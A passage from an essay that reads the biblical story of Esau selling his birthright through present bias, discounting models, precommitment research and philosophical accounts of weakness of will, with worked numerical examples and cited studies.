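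The obvious reply is that Esau made no counter-offer, and Genesis doesn't say that he took the matter to his father, who preferred him to Jacob. Radak thought that Esau did not feel cheated even after eating, but also that God punished Jacob for the sale, because a younger brother should not try to escape the respect he owes an older one.

Jacob's insistence on an oath before the meal is some of the best evidence in the story that Esau acted impulsively. According to Radak, Jacob feared Esau would change his mind once he had eaten. If so, Jacob believed that hunger was driving the sale, and he knew his brother better than any commentator did. But Jacob may only have been careful, since the birthright was valuable and he had no other security.

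### Distrust of the future

Esau may have doubted that the birthright would ever be worth anything. In Rashi's commentary, Esau calls it unstable because the tribe of Levi would one day take over the firstborn's priestly duties. In his own family, Isaac had already inherited ahead of his older half-brother Ishmael. God had also told Rebekah before the twins were born that the elder would serve the younger, though Genesis never says that Esau knew this.

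The modern version of this defence draws on the marshmallow test. In the early follow-ups, children who had waited longer for a second treat, most of them from a preschool at Stanford University, later did better at school and had fewer problems with drugs. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan retested the link in 2018 with a larger, more varied group. Among children whose mothers had no college degree, each extra minute of waiting at age four was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at fifteen. This was half the size of the original correlation, and controlling for family background, home environment and early ability reduced it by another two-thirds. Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, go further and say the association disappears after the controls.

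Jessica Sperber and colleagues followed 702 of the participants to age 26 and reported the results in 2024. Waiting time correlated only weakly with education (0.17) and body mass index (−0.17), and almost none of its links with adult outcomes remained significant after the researchers controlled for other factors.

These studies are about what waiting predicts, not why some children don't wait. To explain that, Sinai and Synapses cites the sociologist Jessica Calarco, who argued that poorer children have good reason to take what is in front of them because food in the pantry today may be gone tomorrow. It compares Esau, as a hunter, to those children and adds that he had come home empty-handed, a detail that isn't in Genesis.

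*Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* supports this defence more directly. In its experiment, children in the baseline group waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900. The average was 535 seconds after failed commitments with bad outcomes and 394 seconds after failed commitments with good ones. Unreliability seems to have reduced waiting more than disappointment did.

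Whether distrust explains Esau's choice depends on what he distrusted. An uncertain food supply is a good reason to eat when he can, but not to give up an inheritance, unless the inheritance is uncertain too. He may instead have doubted that the sale was valid. In one midrash, a rabbinic retelling, he boasts to his friends that Jacob has paid for something Jacob could not legally acquire. If Esau believed that, he thought he could have the stew and keep his birthright, which would explain why he later introduced himself to Isaac as the firstborn.

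### Why different causes look alike

Ericson and Laibson call preferences "present-focused" when people are more likely to choose an immediate pleasure than they would be if all the consequences were delayed by the same amount of time. Someone who picks ice cream for today but kale for tomorrow is present-focused. Ericson and Laibson avoid the word "bias" because it implies a mistake. Present bias is one possible cause, but temptation, unreliable promises and an unclear view of the future can all produce the same pattern.

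Suppose that Esau has a discount factor of 0.9 and no present bias, but believes any promise has only an 80 percent chance of being kept. At the meal, the stew is in front of him and worth 10. The birthright is only a promise, so his doubt lowers its value from 12.2 to 9.7, and he sells. Ten years earlier, the stew and the birthright were both promises, worth 2.8 and 3.4 to him, so he preferred the birthright. His choices match those of a man with a β of 0.8.

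His preferences are nonetheless consistent. Had someone asked him ten years earlier what he would want to do if the stew really were in front of him, he would have said "sell". The question removes his doubt about the stew, which raises its value to 3.5, just above the birthright's 3.4. A man with present bias would still have answered "keep" to the same question.

Esau could have been willing to sell years in advance if he faced a constant risk of death or thought little of the birthright, so neither explanation depends on a focus on the present. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict about his behavior before the meal, which Genesis doesn't cover, and after it. His contempt for the birthright afterwards fits a low valuation or a short life expectancy better than a craving, but his complaint in chapter 27 fits the view that he later thought he got a bad deal.

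| Explanation | Before the meal | At the meal | After the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Plans to keep the birthright | Sells because the stew is immediate | Wishes he had kept it |
| Starvation | Would sell only to save his life | Sells for any food that will keep him alive | Would make the same choice again, but may resent Jacob |
| Craving | Plans to keep it, at least when he is not hungry | Sells, but would refuse on a full stomach | Wants it back once he is full |
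| Risk of death | Would sell cheaply on any day | Sells even if he is only slightly hungry | Changes his mind only if his life becomes safer |
| Low valuation | Would sell it for very little | Sells without much thought | Doesn't care |
| Unfair bargaining | Would expect a much better price | Accepts because Jacob has the only food | Complains about Jacob and the terms |
| Distrust of the future | Prefers goods in hand to promises | Sells because the stew is certain | Minds only if the inheritance proves secure |

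## Precommitment and weakness of will

A man with present bias plans to keep his birthright and then sells it when the food is in front of him. If he knew this about himself, he could arrange in advance to make the sale impossible. Economists call this precommitment, which means restricting one's later options so as to carry out a present plan.

### Ulysses and Esau

The usual example of precommitment is Ulysses. In Homer's *Odyssey* he has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe warns him, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song he begs them to let him go, and they tie him tighter.

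Strotz (1956) gave economists their first formal theory of such behaviour in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He argued that people who do not discount exponentially have a reason to constrain their own later choices. In 1979, the philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment. Ainslie (2012) recounts in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that Elster thought Ulysses' situation was typical of choice in a world full of temptations.

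Strotz considered precommitment common and perfectly rational. His examples, which Laibson quotes in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), include Christmas savings clubs, joining the army and marrying to settle down. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

Like Ulysses, Esau binds himself, since his oath makes the sale hard to undo. Strotz wrote of people in debt that "inability to default is the force of the commitment," and Jacob seems to have understood this. But Ulysses gives his orders while he still wants to get home, and the crew who enforce them cannot hear the Sirens' song. Esau is already hungry when he swears, and Jacob, who asks for the oath, gains by it.

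In the β-δ example, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. Before Esau sees the food, he intends to keep his birthright, and an hour after the meal he would gladly take it back. Jacob has him swear in between, during the only period when he wants to sell.

The oath did help the hungry Esau in one way, since Jacob might not have fed him on a bare promise.

### What protection would have been worth

Whether Esau would have wanted protection depends on whether he was a sophisticated agent, who foresees his own preference reversals, or a naive one, who does not.

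Before the meal, β reduces the value of both options equally, so Esau prefers keeping the birthright, worth 12.2 units of utility at the time of the meal, to the stew, worth 10. A sophisticated Esau knows that he will sell anyway unless something stops him, so he would give up as much as 2.2 units at the meal to make the sale impossible. He would give up less if he had to do it earlier, because present bias also makes him reluctant to part with anything immediately. If he had to give up the units the day before the meal, he would part with at most 1.5, and ten years before it only 0.5.

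A naive Esau would not pay anyone to make him refuse the stew, because he expects to refuse it anyway.

Most people probably fall somewhere between full naivety and full awareness of their present bias. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) compared how often 1,248 members of an American gym expected to exercise with how often they did. They estimated an average β of 0.55, but members forecast their own behaviour as if it were 0.84. If Esau had those values and a δ of 0.9, he would expect to value the birthright at 10.2 when offered the meal, which is worth 10 to him, and so expect to keep it. When the time came, he would value the birthright at only 6.7 and sell. He would know he had some present bias, but underestimate it by enough that he would pay no more for protection against selling than a fully naive man.

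### Ways to stop the sale

The simplest protection against an impulsive sale is to make the birthright impossible to sell. The medieval rule against transferring things that do not yet exist might have had this effect, but the Rosh held that an oath could make such a transfer binding. A ban would also have removed Jacob's reason for withholding the food. He might then have given Esau the stew or traded it for a share of Esau's next kill.

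But if Jacob would really have let Esau starve, the ban could have killed him. Suppose the rest of Esau's life is worth another 100 units to him at the meal. He gains 2.2 units from the ban when his hunger is ordinary and loses 110 when it is deadly, so the ban is worth having only if the chance of deadly hunger is below about 2 percent.

A waiting period, in which Esau could cancel the sale, is gentler but easier to defeat. It would work well if he ate first and decided afterwards. But Jacob could foresee this and would presumably keep the stew until the period ended, when Esau would face the same choice and be hungrier. If Esau was starving, the waiting period would also prevent him from making a binding offer for food he needed at once.

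Laibson's illiquid asset avoids the problem of a second temptation. In his model, people hold some of their wealth in an asset that takes one period to sell or borrow against. If the period is a day, Esau can order the sale of his birthright today but cannot eat until tomorrow. Since neither the meal nor the birthright is then immediate, he keeps the birthright, as he would have chosen to do the day before the meal. He faces the same delay tomorrow, so he refuses again.

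A one-day delay is not long enough for every kind of discounter. The hyperbolic Esau with k = 1 prefers the stew starting about 1.2 years before the meal, so he would need a longer delay than that. Either delay would be as bad as a ban for a man who needs food tonight.

Laibson compares illiquid assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they yield a lot over time but lose much of their value if the owner tries to get it all at once. His main examples are pensions and houses, and he calculates that over two-thirds of American households' domestic assets in 1994 were illiquid. He also suggests that easier access to credit may have made people worse off by removing this protection against impulsive spending. A birthright would ordinarily be about as illiquid as an asset can be, since it pays nothing until the father dies and hardly anyone can buy it, but Jacob's offer briefly gave Esau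 a way to sell his.

Esau could not easily have protected himself by private contract, such as by promising to pay a neighbour a large penalty if he ever sold his birthright. Laibson points out that a person's later self can renegotiate such contracts, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties unrelated to any real loss.

### Whether people want to be bound

Some people do accept limits on themselves. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that restricted access to their savings, and 202 (28 percent) opened one.

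Products that help people commit to a choice in advance are rare outside experiments. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) could name few besides software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He adds that even people who accept a commitment when it is free will seldom pay for it.

Naivety is part of the reason people don't commit themselves in advance, but Laibson (2015), in *Why don’t present-biased agents make commitments?*, shows that sophisticated people may refuse commitments too. In his example, a one-off chore costs $5 for every day a person puts it off, and the effort of doing it varies unpredictably from day to day, from nothing to the equivalent of $40. With a β of 0.7, even someone who fully expects to procrastinate would turn down a free deadline, because she would rather be able to wait for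 an easy day. If the effort varies less, she may accept a free deadline, but in most cases she would not pay $5 for one.

Esau had far more at stake than a chore, but to protect himself he would also have had to foresee the danger. If he thought there was a one in twenty chance that he would ever come home famished to a brother who wanted the birthright, protection worth 2.2 at the meal would have an expected value of only about 0.1 beforehand.

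The closest modern parallel to the sale is probably the pawnshop. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,500 customers of a lender in Mexico City who handed over gold jewellery for a loan of 70 percent of its value. Of those surveyed, 89 percent said they were pawning because of an emergency. Borrowers who did not repay in time lost the gold and whatever they had already paid. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering the gold at 92 percent, but only 54 percent of those on the usual contract recovered it.

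Each day, a computer determined which contract each of six branches would offer. Some borrowers got the usual contract, which let them pay whenever they liked within the term. Others had to make three monthly payments, with a 2 percent fee if they were late, and a third group could choose either contract. Requiring monthly payments reduced defaults by 17.5 percent and borrowers' costs by 19 percent. Only 11 percent of those with a choice chose monthly payments, though the savings were at least as large for the kind of borrower who would have turned them down.

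Impatience is an unlikely reason for refusing the repayment schedule, since only discount rates of over 1,000 percent would justify it. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because people who are sure they will repay see no need for help. However, neither overconfidence nor present bias, as their survey measured them, predicted who chose the schedule. The experiment also tested personal promises to pay with no fee attached, and these had no effect. Jacob may have been wise to want more than Esau's word, though an oath before God was presumably more binding than a promise to a pawnbroker.

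Experiments with food show the same pattern. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger let people who had ordered groceries in advance commit to their orders. About half did, and those whose choices were most inconsistent were less likely to. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (2024), Zeidler found that people in a college canteen who took up a commitment device already exercised self-control, while those who declined it were present-biased. If Esau needed such a device, he would probably have declined it.

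Asking for precommitment doesn't prove self-knowledge. Carrera and colleagues offered gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they made a target number of visits over four weeks. Depending on the target, between 32 and 64 percent chose the conditional payment. But when the condition was to make fewer visits than the target, 27 to 34 percent still chose it, which makes little sense as self-control. Many seem to have misjudged the offer, and the researchers estimate that those who took the contracts to exercise more were worse off on average. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment in which low-income clients chose their own penalties for missing payments, and 55 percent defaulted and lost money.

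### Was Esau weak-willed?

Philosophers use the Greek word akrasia for acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best overall. Socrates denied that anyone does this, but Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, was certain that people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Davidson's three conditions: the person acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

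Esau clearly sells his birthright on purpose, but it is doubtful that he thinks he has an alternative, since he says he is about to die. The main difficulty with calling him weak-willed, or akratic, is that he doesn't seem to act against his own judgment. He asks what use the birthright is to him, implying that selling it is sensible. To call him akratic, a reader has to suppose that he didn't believe his own argument.

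Present bias does not settle whether Esau's choice was akratic. Akrasia requires acting against the judgment one holds at the time. In the β-δ model, Esau prefers the stew at the meal. If his judgment has shifted along with his preference, he is doing what he then thinks best, and acting against his earlier judgment counts as a change of mind.

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished two kinds of akrasia, or weakness of will. The weak person deliberates but is kept by passion from acting on his conclusion, while the impetuous person acts on passion without deliberating. Esau seems closer to the impetuous type, because he never concludes that he should keep the birthright. He comes in, demands the "red, red" stew and sells within a few sentences. He does give a reason, but it is a single rhetorical question and shows little deliberation.

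Aristotle also contrasted the akratic person with the self-indulgent one, who pursues pleasure because he thinks he should. Only the akratic person regrets what he has done. Esau looks self-indulgent by that test in Genesis 25, where he eats, leaves and despises his birthright. But self-indulgence is a settled character, and one meal is poor evidence of that, particularly since Esau was hungry and defended his choice by talking about death rather than pleasure. If Rashbam was right that Esau later wanted the birthright back, he looks more like the akratic person.

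Aristotle also judged self-control by comparison with most people. As *Weakness of the Will* explains, he described the self-controlled person as one who masters even temptations that defeat most people, and the akratic person as one who gives way to temptations that most people can master. By this standard, Esau may have been no worse than average if most people as hungry as he was would have sold their birthright, though nobody has tested this.

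Richard Holton argued in 1999 that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is abandoning a resolution too readily, rather than akrasia (acting against one's better judgment). A resolution, in his sense, is an intention that someone forms to resist an inclination he expects to feel. Someone who knows he will feel lazy on Tuesday makes a resolution when he decides on Monday to run anyway. He is weak-willed if he then stays at home out of laziness, but not if he stays at home because he has broken his leg.

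Genesis reports no resolution by Esau, so on Holton's account he had none to abandon. If he had told himself that morning that he would never sell, however hungry he came home, the sale would look like weakness of will, unless he was truly starving and had good reason to give way. Oddly, the account also implies that a naive man, who never foresees temptation and so has no reason to resolve against it, could sell every time and never count as weak-willed. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* defends the older view that akrasia is the central case, and treats broken resolutions as failed attempts to deal with it. Holton later moved away from a single definition. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he and Joshua May concluded from experiments that the ordinary idea is a loose cluster, in which several factors affect how people apply the term.

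If Esau did have a resolution, his question about the birthright could be an excuse for breaking it. Alison McIntyre argued in 2006 that making such an excuse is usually worse than breaking a resolution while admitting that one should have kept it. Someone who admits this has at least stayed clear about his reasons.

### Willpower as a bet on later choices

Precommitment works by removing an option. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, argues that people resist temptation while the option is still open by treating each choice as a test case for similar choices later on. For example, a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink tonight because taking it would destroy her confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she would have little reason to refuse it.

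The theory depends on the hyperbola falling slowly at long delays, which lets a series of distant rewards add up to a large value. Suppose the hyperbolic Esau chose every year between a stew worth 10 and a new birthright worth 100 twenty years later. At the time of the first choice, the first stew is worth more than the first birthright, 10 to 4.8. If he treats the first five choices as a single decision, the stews are still worth more, 22.8 to 21.8, but with six choices the birthrights are worth more, 25.7 to 24.5.

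Ainslie thinks β-δ discounting explains this effect poorly, because it can produce it only if a person's long-run discounting is already mild. A δ of 0.9 is mild enough, and three choices would then be enough to produce the effect.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea in 2001 by offering students a series of five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Far more students chose the larger sums when they decided all five at once than when they decided each in turn. The results fell in between for a third group, who decided each in turn after the researchers told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Slices of pizza produced the same pattern, and rats choosing between amounts of sugar water were also more patient when one choice settled three trials. Ainslie concedes that direct evidence for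 the rest of his theory, in which people bargain with their future selves, is hard to get.

Esau has only one birthright, so selling it cannot set a precedent for selling others. The alcoholic's single drink does little harm in itself but puts at risk the long series of sober days that could follow, whereas Esau's sale does all its damage at once. He could have seen the sale as a test of something broader, such as whether he was the kind of man who bargains away family property when hungry, but nothing he says suggests that he did.

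The theory would apply better if Jacob had made the same offer every time Esau came home hungry, but Genesis records only one offer. With repeated offers, Esau would have had little reason to refuse one day unless he expected to refuse the next day as well, and each refusal would have made it easier for him to believe that he would refuse again.
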